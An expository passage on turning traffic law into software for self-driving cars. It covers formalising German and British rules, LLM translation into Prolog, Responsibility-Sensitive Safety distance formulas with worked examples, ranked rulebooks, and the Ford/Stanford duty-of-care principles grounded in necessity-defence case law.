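These figures don't show how often drivers break the law, because a formula can be stricter or more lenient than a court. The stop-sign formula requires a standstill of 3 seconds within a metre of the line, so a driver who stops for 2 seconds fails. The motorway test was lenient in one respect, because its safe distance assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. More drivers would have failed if the distance had been long enough for human reactions. Esterle and colleagues also used the recordings to refine their definitions, so their results are a less independent measure of human compliance.

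### Where the law resists programming

Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, examined Dutch traffic law for five features that have traditionally made law hard to model on a computer: exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague or open-ended terms, changes in the rules, and the need for common sense. According to Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Prakken still considers a formal representation essential for reliable reasoning and argues that traffic rules have a clear structure of conditions and obligations. German and British rules illustrate all five difficulties.

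Exceptions are hard to program partly because some of them replace one duty with another. A driver must stop at a red light, but must make way if an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. Manas and Paschke first wrote the ordinary rule that a car stops before the line at a red light. They then added an alternative, so that the car either stops before the line or crosses it with a priority vehicle behind. But a car that stays put and blocks the ambulance still satisfies this formula because it meets the first alternative, even though Manas and Paschke themselves describe that behaviour as a violation. Because the formula only permits the car to make way, a second rule would have to state the legal duty to do so.

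Testing exceptions is also difficult because they are rare in recorded traffic, so Manas and Paschke created them by editing simulated scenes by hand. Each rule took about 2.7 seconds to check, and a car at 50 km/h travels 37 metres in that time. They suggest running such checks only when needed, such as when an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) handles exceptions by checking first whether a vehicle broke a rule and then whether it had an excuse. The paper expresses some of the British Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into Prolog, a programming language that answers questions by deduction from facts and rules. In the simulation, a monitor acts as a traffic camera and records a potential violation whenever a vehicle moves through a red light. A second program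 then checks whether the vehicle had permission. An ambulance's violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty, while an ordinary car's is "punishable". This resembles the way a court works, and the program can explain its reasoning in readable English. But the simulation has only three roads and two junctions, and it assumes that the sensors are always right.

Traffic rules can conflict because lawmakers don't always specify which rule takes priority. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, yet drivers must also let others in one by one where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues found nothing in the StVO that makes this zipper merge an exception to right of way. A human driver can just slow down and let someone in, but software that has to satisfy both rules as formulas needs a ranking, which the StVO doesn't provide.

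Open-ended terms are the most common problem. Lawyers call a term open-textured when the law leaves its limits for later cases to settle. The German researchers replaced such terms with numbers:

| Term in the rule | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Impeding the traffic flow | Driving at least 54 km/h below the speed the car could lawfully and safely reach, with no slow vehicle ahead |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
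| Passing slow traffic on the right at only "slightly higher" speed | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Endangering another vehicle at a junction | Making it brake noticeably within 15 metres, or being in its path less than 1 second before it arrives or half a second after it leaves |

Some numbers have a legal basis. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a German court set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues applied the same figure to cars because they had found no other. Researchers can also take numbers from driving data. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a project that examined hundreds of lane changes to determine how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others. Using driving data this way makes common practice part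 of how the law is defined. That may be reasonable for lane position, but it would be hard to defend for following distance, because more than a third of the recorded motorway drivers got it wrong.

Another team, which included a car manufacturer and a law firm, avoided choosing a single number when it formalised 111 StVO rules for motorway driving. Because the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote each one in two versions, according to its report in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). One version detects only clear compliance, and the other only clear violations. If a gap of 50 metres is plainly sufficient and one of 10 metres plainly isn't, a gap of 25 metres may satisfy neither test. This is more faithful to the law, since it leaves doubtful cases open. It suits an investigator, who can pass those cases to a lawyer. A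 motion planner can't do that, but it can aim for clear compliance, which will sometimes make the car drive more cautiously than the law requires.

The work is never finished, because traffic rules change and differ between places. Manas, Keser and Knoll found that most projects have covered only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic junctions, and they call encoding and maintaining even one country's full code daunting. Every jurisdiction also needs its own version. For example, a right turn on red is legal in most American states but illegal in some countries. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes an Australian project that encoded Queensland's overtaking rules and tested them with simulated manoeuvres, which it relied on experts to interpret. Manas and Paschke note that formal rules have an advantage when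 the law changes, because an engineer can edit a formula, whereas a neural network may need costly retraining.

Human drivers use common sense to fill in what a rule leaves unstated. Sartor and colleagues distinguish the Highway Code's "MUST" rules, which restate legal duties, from its advice on what a good driver should do, such as "take extra care" and "look around". A person knows that extra care near a school means slowing down and watching the gaps between parked cars, but for a program, someone has to think of each of these behaviours and write a separate rule for it.

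### Translation by language models

Language models have learned much of this background knowledge, so researchers have started using them to translate the rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. The model had to turn each rule into Prolog, using a supplied list of 60 conditions where possible.

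The researchers compared three methods. The first gave the model 19 worked examples in ordinary English and had it translate the rule directly, which produced 12 correct translations out of 20. The second put the examples and the rule in a loose form of Logical English, which produced 11 correct translations. The third used no examples. The model first identified who must do what and under which conditions, then described the road scene, including unstated facts such as that a solid line separates opposing traffic. Finally, it wrote the code and explained it. With this method, 15 translations were correct.

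With only 20 rules, a lead of three is weak evidence for the new method, and the mistakes are more informative. One rule set aside a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, and direct translation changed the "or" to "and". All three methods failed on a rule about narrow lanes, which says drivers must not begin to overtake if they cannot do so without crossing the solid line. The models missed the causal link between the narrow lane and the ban. "Stop until the light turns green" also tended to become a permanent prohibition, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.

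A current model would probably make fewer logical mistakes than GPT-4.1, but better reasoning alone won't solve another problem that Zin and colleagues found. When a rule called for a safe distance, the model often wrote a condition named "safe_distance" without giving it a number. That translation is faithful, since the legislators gave no number either. A model could propose one, but it has no authority to decide what the law requires. Another of the 20 rules lets drivers cross the solid line "only in exceptional cases" but doesn't list those cases. Two of its three translations still counted as correct.

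Language models can also interpret the law while the car is driving. Manas, Keser and Knoll describe an experimental system that retrieves the traffic laws relevant to a scene and uses a language model to advise the planner, for instance to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. The same system could drive in another country if given that country's laws. But the model might invent a rule or misread an exception, and the car would act on that interpretation before anyone had checked it. The researchers consider it safer for legal experts to write the rules in restricted English and for conventional software to convert them predictably into temporal logic.

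### What gets lost

Traffic rules keep their meaning best in formal translation when they already describe something physical. Bans on reversing, posted speed limits and signed priority lose almost nothing. For priority, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff gave each sign a number for each direction of travel, so that a vehicle with priority 5 goes before one with priority 2. A formal speed limit leaves out the leniency of enforcement, and one project that Manas, Keser and Knoll describe added a 5% tolerance to imitate it.

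When a rule with open-ended terms is turned into a formula, it keeps its structure but loses its flexibility. Maierhofer and colleagues see this as an improvement. They say traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas a self-driving car records the scene around it and can apply a precise rule. Zin and colleagues say the rules are vague because drafters want them to fit many situations, and better recordings don't remove that need. For example, after a cut-in, a careful driver with a lorry close behind might take 5 seconds to restore the gap because braking harder would be dangerous. A judge could accept this, but the formula allows 3 seconds regardless of the lorry.

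Other rules change meaning or are left out when they are formalized. The StVO requires drivers to move back to the right as soon as possible after overtaking. Esterle and colleagues turned this into a ban on moving back before there is a safe distance, so a car that never moves back complies with their version. They left the duty to keep right for later work. One exception to that duty applies when "traffic density justifies" it, and they found no density values that a self-driving car could use.

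The StVO also requires drivers to leave enough sideways distance from other road users when overtaking. Esterle and colleagues didn't formalise this requirement because they expected any motion planner to leave enough room. Their rules were for motorways and similar roads and, like the work on junctions, excluded cyclists and pedestrians. For a cyclist on a narrow road, the sideways gap is the most important part of the overtaking rule.

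## Putting numbers on "safe distance" and "reasonable speed"

American traffic codes commonly require drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance from the vehicle ahead. A logical formula can specify that a car must always keep that distance, but the car's planner needs a figure in metres. The best-known way to calculate one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that define safe distances and proper responses. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. The paper came from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

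They wanted a standard that engineers could verify before putting cars on the road, without driving the billions of miles that statistical proof requires. They point out that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

### The distance to the car ahead

The RSS following distance comes from a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car happens to be accelerating, takes a moment to respond and then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

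d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at up to *a* during that time and then brakes at *b* or more, while the front car brakes at up to *B*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the acceleration is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

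1. At a constant speed, the rear car would cover 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before braking.
2. Accelerating during that half-second adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres and brings its speed to 21 m/s.
3. Braking from 21 m/s takes another 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres.
4. The front car travels 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops, which gives the rear car that much more room.

The required gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the third step covers 36.8 metres and the required gap falls to about 22 metres.

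Driving instructors teach the simpler rule of staying two seconds behind the car in front. At 20 m/s that is also 40 metres, but the two methods agree only around this speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the weaker brakes, the formula requires 14 metres at 10 m/s and 79 metres at 30 m/s, while the two-second rule gives 20 and 60. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020) modelled a human driver following a driverless car and found two seconds sufficient only below about 50 km/h. The rule also does not account for the front car's speed. For a car approaching a stationary queue at 20 m/s, it still gives 40 metres, while the formula requires 65.

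### What the proof assumes

In RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum. The rear car may keep accelerating at up to *a* during its response time, but must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead. The car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the gap becomes too small, there is by definition still room for the required response. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof for cars travelling in the same direction.

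The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than B or rolls backwards, and the rear car responds and brakes as well as the formula requires. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS also can't guarantee safety if the sensors miss the car ahead.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car before either has stopped. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a required gap of zero, but the rear car gains 4 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it needs at least that much room. The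 paper adds terms to cover such cases.

Whether a following distance is safe also depends on how other drivers behave. Suppose the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The rear car, which had been following at a safe distance, is now much too close to the stationary vehicle. RSS lets the rear car assume that the front car keeps its own safe distance from whatever is ahead, since motorway traffic could hardly flow otherwise. If the rear car then crashes, it isn't responsible, and the car that swerved wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clear culprit. They prove that if everyone followed RSS, a situation they call "utopia", no collisions would occur.

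### Cutting in, giving way and blocked views

The first of the five rules in RSS is not to hit someone from behind. The second is not to cut in recklessly, which requires a sideways version of the formula. Two cars must be far enough apart that, if they drift towards each other for the whole response time and then brake their sideways movement, a small margin remains between them. A situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Otherwise, driving alongside a car in the next lane would break the rules.

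The third rule is that "right of way is given, not taken". A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if it has room to stop. If it could have stopped but hits the other car, RSS can assign it all the blame. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* acknowledges that people would often blame the other driver too, but treats this strictness as a reason for a self-driving car never to insist on its right of way. Under the fifth rule, a car that can avoid an accident without causing another must do so, even if it has to cross a lane line.

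The fourth rule, to be careful where visibility is limited, requires a definition of reasonable speed. Mobileye gives the example of a car passing a row of parked cars. A child chasing a ball at 10 km/h could run out between them, and the car's front camera might first detect the child when only 0.3 metres of road remain. At 1 m/s, the car needs more than 0.4 metres to stop. To rule out every collision, it would have to drive slower than 1 m/s, less than walking pace.

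RSS avoids this by letting the car assume that hidden road users behave reasonably. At a blind junction, the car must approach slowly enough to be safe from any hidden vehicle travelling up to a set speed, but it can disregard faster ones. Beside parked cars, it can assume that a hidden pedestrian won't dart out. A "reasonable" speed therefore depends on how fast the programmer expects hidden road users to move.

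Mobileye adds a test of blame for when that assumption fails. The car must have been travelling at a reasonable speed, must not have accelerated once the pedestrian came into view, and must have braked. Its average speed from when the pedestrian appeared until the impact must also have been lower than the pedestrian's. A car that hits the running child at 30 km/h fails the test, but one that hits the child at a slow walking pace can pass, in which case the child is at fault. It is odd to blame a five-year-old for a crash, though the test may be a workable way to check the software.

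### Who chooses the numbers

Each parameter is a judgement about acceptable risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the front car's hardest braking were assumed to be infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic couldn't flow normally. But any realistic limit leaves out some cases. According to Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the default settings of an open-source RSS library, modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². If the front car in the worked example did so, a rear car that had kept its 40 metres and then braked at only 4 m/s² could hit it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). Setting the limit at 8 m/s² means judging such stops rare enough to accept the risk for the people in both cars.

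Intel took its braking values, 4 and 8 m/s², from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. It chose its sideways values, 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, so that a car would need exactly half a metre of room on each side, which is what a 2-metre-wide car has in the middle of a 3-metre lane. Intel avoided larger values because they would have made it unsafe to drive next to anyone.

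*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) also started from a familiar answer. It set the rear car's braking so that the gap roughly matched the German "halber Tacho" rule, under which a driver at 100 km/h stays 50 metres behind. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, chose values they considered reasonable for average passenger cars. For two cars at 20 m/s, these choices give very different gaps:

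| Source of the values | Response time (s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, stronger brakes | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 22 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 32 m |
| Worked example, weaker brakes | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 m |
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 10 | 55 m |
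| Intel | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 66 m |

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes standard 2846, which lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in common situations (overview in IEEE, 2022). When a self-driving car is following another vehicle, for instance, developers must consider a limit on how hard that vehicle might brake, but the standard gives only a symbol for the limit, not a number. It calls behaviour "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Pedestrian speeds in the studies that IEEE collected range from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters in the world. A later guide explains how to find and validate values but leaves the choice to developers (IEEE, 2024).

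Regulators have set a few values. IEEE's overview cites a German rule that lets a car assume vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would lengthen the 40-metre gap to 45 metres. It also cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which treats braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE knew of no other such assumptions in regulation at the time. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* says that an industry alliance in China has approved a standard based on RSS.

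Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values define what every driver may assume about the others. That would make the choice public. It would also suit manufacturers, who could cite an official number after a crash.

Researchers have tried to take the values from recorded traffic instead. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing this and evaluates it with driving data from Los Angeles. *SafeCast* (2025) describes software that estimates braking and acceleration limits from the past movements of surrounding vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. Recordings can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but someone still has to decide what frequency is acceptable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting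 a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

### How often people break the rules

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the first two RSS rules on 29 recordings of highway traffic. The recordings lasted about seven seconds on average. About 5.9% of the trajectories they monitored broke the rules, or 12.3% once they added a further rule. The first figure is low partly because those rules apply when a safe situation becomes dangerous, so a driver who tailgates throughout a recording may never trigger them.

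The result also depends heavily on the parameter values. In one busy scene, the researchers counted 204 violations with their own values. Raising the assumed response time from half a second to two seconds increased the count to 606, because a slower response requires a longer gap. Across all the values they tried, the count ranged from 20 to 902 for the same driving.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked a safe-distance rule on 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public dataset. Just over half of drivers followed it strictly, and most of the others came close. On the German motorways, 63% of vehicles kept a safe distance by a different calculation. None of these figures reliably measures how common dangerous driving is, but a car that always kept the required distance would probably leave more room than many of the drivers around it.

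### Too timid for traffic?

Drivers tend to move into long gaps. Each time someone does, the self-driving car has to brake to restore the distance, so in dense traffic it may keep falling back. Long gaps also reduce how many cars a road can carry. With 5-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 2,700 cars an hour with 22-metre gaps but only 1,600 with 40-metre gaps.

Merging is harder still. Intel's settings allow other drivers two seconds to respond and assume that they may accelerate hard during that time. A car joining a lane at 20 m/s would therefore need 113 metres between itself and the driver behind, and dense traffic has no such gaps. Intel acknowledges that the values may need adjusting, and one of its suggestions is to assume that nobody accelerates beyond the speed limit. If the driver behind is already at the limit, the required gap falls to 65 metres.

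Poor road conditions can greatly increase the worst-case following distance. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated required gaps from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one that can barely slow down, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one with a good grip on the road. Always keeping the longest gap would be impractical on a dry day, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into small sets of conditions, such as a dry, fairly flat highway at 54 to 56 mph, and calculating the worst case for each. In good conditions, their example gap falls to about 40 metres. The same approach could set speeds beside parked cars, with more caution if a ball has just rolled into the road. The car must then recognise its current conditions and those ahead, such as ice on a bridge it hasn't reached yet.

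Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS with this objection in mind. They accept that a careful driver may make others slow down, so a merging car only has to leave the driver behind enough room to brake reasonably. They also expect self-driving cars to respond faster and brake harder than people, which shortens the gap. Their later paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), proposes adding a version of RSS to human-driven cars as a braking aid and argues that this could eliminate accidents without reducing traffic flow. But its guarantee depends on everyone complying, so it doesn't help a self-driving car in today's traffic. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) shows that cars could follow more closely at high speed if they could swerve as well as brake, although they would need room to swerve.

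These replies show that RSS doesn't have to make cars overcautious, but each one relies on another assumption to shorten the gap. With the stronger brakes, the car in the worked example follows at 22 metres, just over a second behind, and would fit into most traffic. If worn brakes then slowed it at only 4 m/s² instead of 6, it could hit the car ahead at 12 m/s (44 km/h).

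## Deciding what to do when rules conflict

Even a car with well-chosen safe distances and a full set of formal traffic rules will sometimes be unable to obey them all. If a fallen tree blocks its lane beside a solid line, the car must either wait behind the tree or cross the line. A planner can choose by weighting penalties for delay and for breaking each rule, but then a long enough delay can outweigh almost any rule. Ranking the rules by priority instead of weighting them avoids this problem.

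### Ranked rules

nuTonomy, a self-driving subsidiary of the car-parts maker Aptiv, used ranked rules in its cars. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, call the ranking a rulebook and explain how it works.

Each rule assigns a number to every possible course of events, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the size of the excess, because a score of only 0 or 1 would give a car that had to break the limit no reason to slow down again quickly. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. They don't rule out any path entirely, because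 a car with only bad options still has to take one.

One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. When all the rules are ranked in a single order, the planner compares paths on the top rule first and uses each lower rule only to break a tie.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a stationary vehicle in the lane. In simplified form, 1 marks a violation:

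| Path | Blocked | Too close to the vehicle | Over the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the rule against being blocked ranks first, the car does not stop. It crosses the line if clearance ranks above lane-keeping, and it stays in its lane and passes with too little clearance if lane-keeping ranks higher. If the rulebook leaves those two rules unranked, the developer may choose either path. Behind the slow cyclist, these three rules work like a soft constraint. The car never passes, because following at a distance breaks none of them.

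Under a strict ranking, the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If clearance ranks above lane-keeping, a car that is one centimetre short of its target gap will cross a solid line to gain that centimetre. Developers can reduce this problem by giving two rules the same rank and adding their scores, but then they have to choose weights again.

nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and regard the rest of the order as open to discussion. In their view, national or global regulations should settle the priorities that affect safety and liability, after public debate, and manufacturers should fill in the rest.

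One of their experiments shows how much the order of the rules matters. They fed the planner of a research car false detections of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those that someone else caused, the planner stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. That ranking limits the company's liability but makes the crash harder. It also spares the vehicle in the opposite lane, which was where it should have been.

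### The Ford and Stanford principles

Engineers from Ford and Stanford reach the same choice from the duty of care instead of the company's liability. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat driving as a social contract, whose terms include the traffic code and also the court decisions and legal principles around it. They turn this contract into four principles:

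- **Principle 0, duty of care.** The car owes a strict duty of care to each road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1, avoiding harm.** The car sets aside a specific provision of the traffic code when (a) this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, (b) it can't avoid the collision while obeying the rules, (c) it predicts that obeying would cause greater harm, and (d) the action breaches no duty of care to another road user.
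- **Principle 2A, explicit rules.** Where a traffic rule is explicit, the car obeys it unless Principle 1 applies.
- **Principle 2B, vague rules.** Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose manoeuvres that help it or other road users get where they are going, provided the risk isn't unreasonable.

Principle 2A matches Gerdes's view that a car shouldn't speed just because the traffic around it does. D'Amato and colleagues also see a benefit for governments. If automated cars strictly obey the code, a legislature can count on a new speed limit to change how they drive, which it can't do with human drivers. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience may slow the cars down. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator.

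### The law behind them

Principle 1 rests on the necessity defence. A driver who pleads it admits breaking the law but argues that nothing else would have prevented a greater harm. In *People v. Morris* (1987), a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a Californian appeal judge wrote that a citizen can't reasonably be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Texas has put the defence in its criminal code, while other states have developed it through case law. D'Amato and colleagues use Florida's standard jury instructions, which contain six conditions. The principles adapt them for a machine:

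| Florida's necessity defence | Ford and Stanford principles |
|---|---|
| The driver reasonably believed in an emergency and hadn't intentionally caused it | The car predicts a collision, whoever caused the emergency |
| The emergency threatened significant harm | Any collision counts as harm, however severe |
| The threat was real, imminent and impending | The collision is imminent |
| The driver had no reasonable alternative and acted out of necessity | No path that obeys the code avoids the collision |
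| The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused | Obeying would cause greater harm, and breaking the rule breaches no duty to anyone else |

The engineers had good reason to drop the requirement that the car not have caused the emergency. Causing it may rule out the defence in court, but the car should still avoid the pedestrian.

The duty of care can require a driver to break the traffic code, whereas necessity only excuses doing so. Many American states base their traffic laws on the Uniform Vehicle Code, which requires due care towards pedestrians "notwithstanding" its other provisions. Under California's civil jury instructions, drivers must keep a lookout and control their speed and movement. The instructions also cite a 1959 ruling, *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles*, under which ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking if swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision.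 A self-driving car that only braked in its lane might therefore fall short of ordinary care.

Some rulings are specific enough for engineers to use directly. Texas requires drivers to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practical". In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's Court of Criminal Appeals explained that drivers commit no offence if they prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues think it safe to extend this to pedestrians and other fallen objects.

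Rulings this useful are rare because few traffic violations reach an appeal court, and each ruling binds only its own state. Developers also can't assume that judges will find a sensible exception in every rule, since courts sometimes apply rules literally. In one Florida case, stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

### Three envelopes

To apply the principles, the planner needs to know when it is failing in its duty to someone and when a collision is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the car, each inside the last:

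- **The ride comfort envelope** is the outermost. If other road users stay beyond it, the car can respond to whatever they do without harsh braking or steering. A manufacturer may set it to suit its brand.
- **The duty of care envelope** is the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. It depends on how hard the car can brake and steer in the current conditions, what others can reasonably expect, and the traffic code.
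- **The collision envelope** is the car's own outline, plus a buffer for errors in sensing.

The duty of care envelope resembles the safe distances in RSS but should be smaller, because RSS distances guarantee more than the law demands. Too large an envelope also rules out escape routes, because the car would treat a harmless swerve as a breach of duty to someone in the next lane. The principles don't include values for the distances, so developers who adopt the principles have to choose their own.

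Anyone who enters the duty of care envelope, or is about to, becomes the "imminent hazard". If the car expects no collision, it must obey the code while it restores the distance. If it does expect one, it looks for a path in this order:

1. Avoid the collision, obey the code and keep the proper distance from everyone.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but allow too little distance from the hazard.
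3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, without bringing anyone else inside the duty of care envelope.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to lessen the collision, still without involving anyone else.

A path that breaks the code must also return to compliance, or reach a safe state, by the end of the planning period, usually about ten seconds. Otherwise the car might avoid one collision but end up stuck on the wrong side of the road, facing another.

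### A swerving cyclist and a double-parked car

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) beside a double solid line when a cyclist riding at 5 m/s on the edge of the road swerves into the lane 30 metres ahead. The car closes the gap at 20 m/s. If it takes half a second to respond, the gap shrinks by 10 metres, and braking at 8 m/s² to match the cyclist's speed takes another 25. The car needs 5 metres more than it has, so it would hit the cyclist at a relative speed of about 9 m/s (32 km/h). Moving 2 metres sideways at an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds after the response, so the car can swerve clear within 28 metres, but it then needs most of the opposite lane to straighten out.

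The collision is imminent, so condition (a) holds. Braking won't prevent it and the lane has no room to pass, so condition (b) holds. Hitting the cyclist is worse than crossing a line, so condition (c) holds too. If the opposite lane is empty, condition (d) is also met and the car crosses the line. If another car is coming, condition (d) fails, and the self-driving car brakes as hard as it can in its own lane and probably hits the cyclist. A bend that hides the opposite lane is nearly as bad as an oncoming car, because D'Amato and colleagues warn that a court may call a swerve into an unseen area negligent.

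Suppose the cyclist swerves out 36 metres ahead. Braking alone leaves a metre to spare, so condition (b) fails and the car has to stay in its lane, although crossing into an empty lane would give the cyclist far more room. But if the developer has set the collision buffer wider than a metre, the near miss counts as a collision and the car may cross, so whether crossing is legal depends on a margin the developer chose.

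A self-driving car can stop behind a double-parked car, so no collision is imminent and Principle 1 doesn't apply. Whether it may cross the line to pass depends on the wording of the code. If the code bans crossing without exception, Principle 2A requires the car to wait until the other driver comes back. D'Amato and colleagues use a code that bans crossing except to avoid a "hazard or obstruction". Under Principle 2B, the developer may treat the double-parked car as an obstruction and let the self-driving car pass when it is reasonably safe.

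If a self-driving car has to drive 30 metres in the opposite lane at 5 m/s to pass, it spends 6 seconds there. An oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 90 metres in that time, so the self-driving car needs a clear view of more than 120 metres. If it can't see that far, it should wait or, as the principles also allow, ask a person for advice.

The difficult step is deciding which rules are vague. For example, a car may pass a cyclist riding at 13 km/h if the cyclist counts as an obstruction, but otherwise it has to follow for miles. D'Amato and colleagues want regulators, not programmers, to decide which laws a car should follow, but programmers regain some of that power if they can classify a word in the law as open to judgement.

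### The trolley problem

The case with the oncoming car is close to a trolley problem, but the answer under the principles doesn't depend on counting lives. The cyclist created the emergency, so the car does everything it can for the cyclist short of involving the oncoming driver. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes argues that developers can't avoid having some answer, even if they say they aren't programming trolley problems. When a collision is unavoidable, their car will do something, whether or not anyone designed that response.

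He and his co-authors reject minimising total harm partly because nobody can reliably predict how a collision several seconds away will turn out, or how the other people involved will react. Minimising harm can also have perverse results. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a car that hits a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is more likely to survive. Gerdes also expects that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would face significant liability.

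The principles are hardest to defend when the harm to the bystander is trivial. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, and the car can save them only by scraping a car travelling beside it at the same speed. The scrape would probably damage only some paintwork, yet Principle 0 forbids it. It even forbids a near miss that would only make the other driver brake, if the swerve brings the other car inside the duty of care envelope. Most people would want a human driver to swerve, and a Florida jury weighing the harm avoided against the harm caused would probably excuse it. D'Amato and colleagues deliberately made the principles stricter than the law they come from, because this reduces the weighing of harms to whether a collision occurs.

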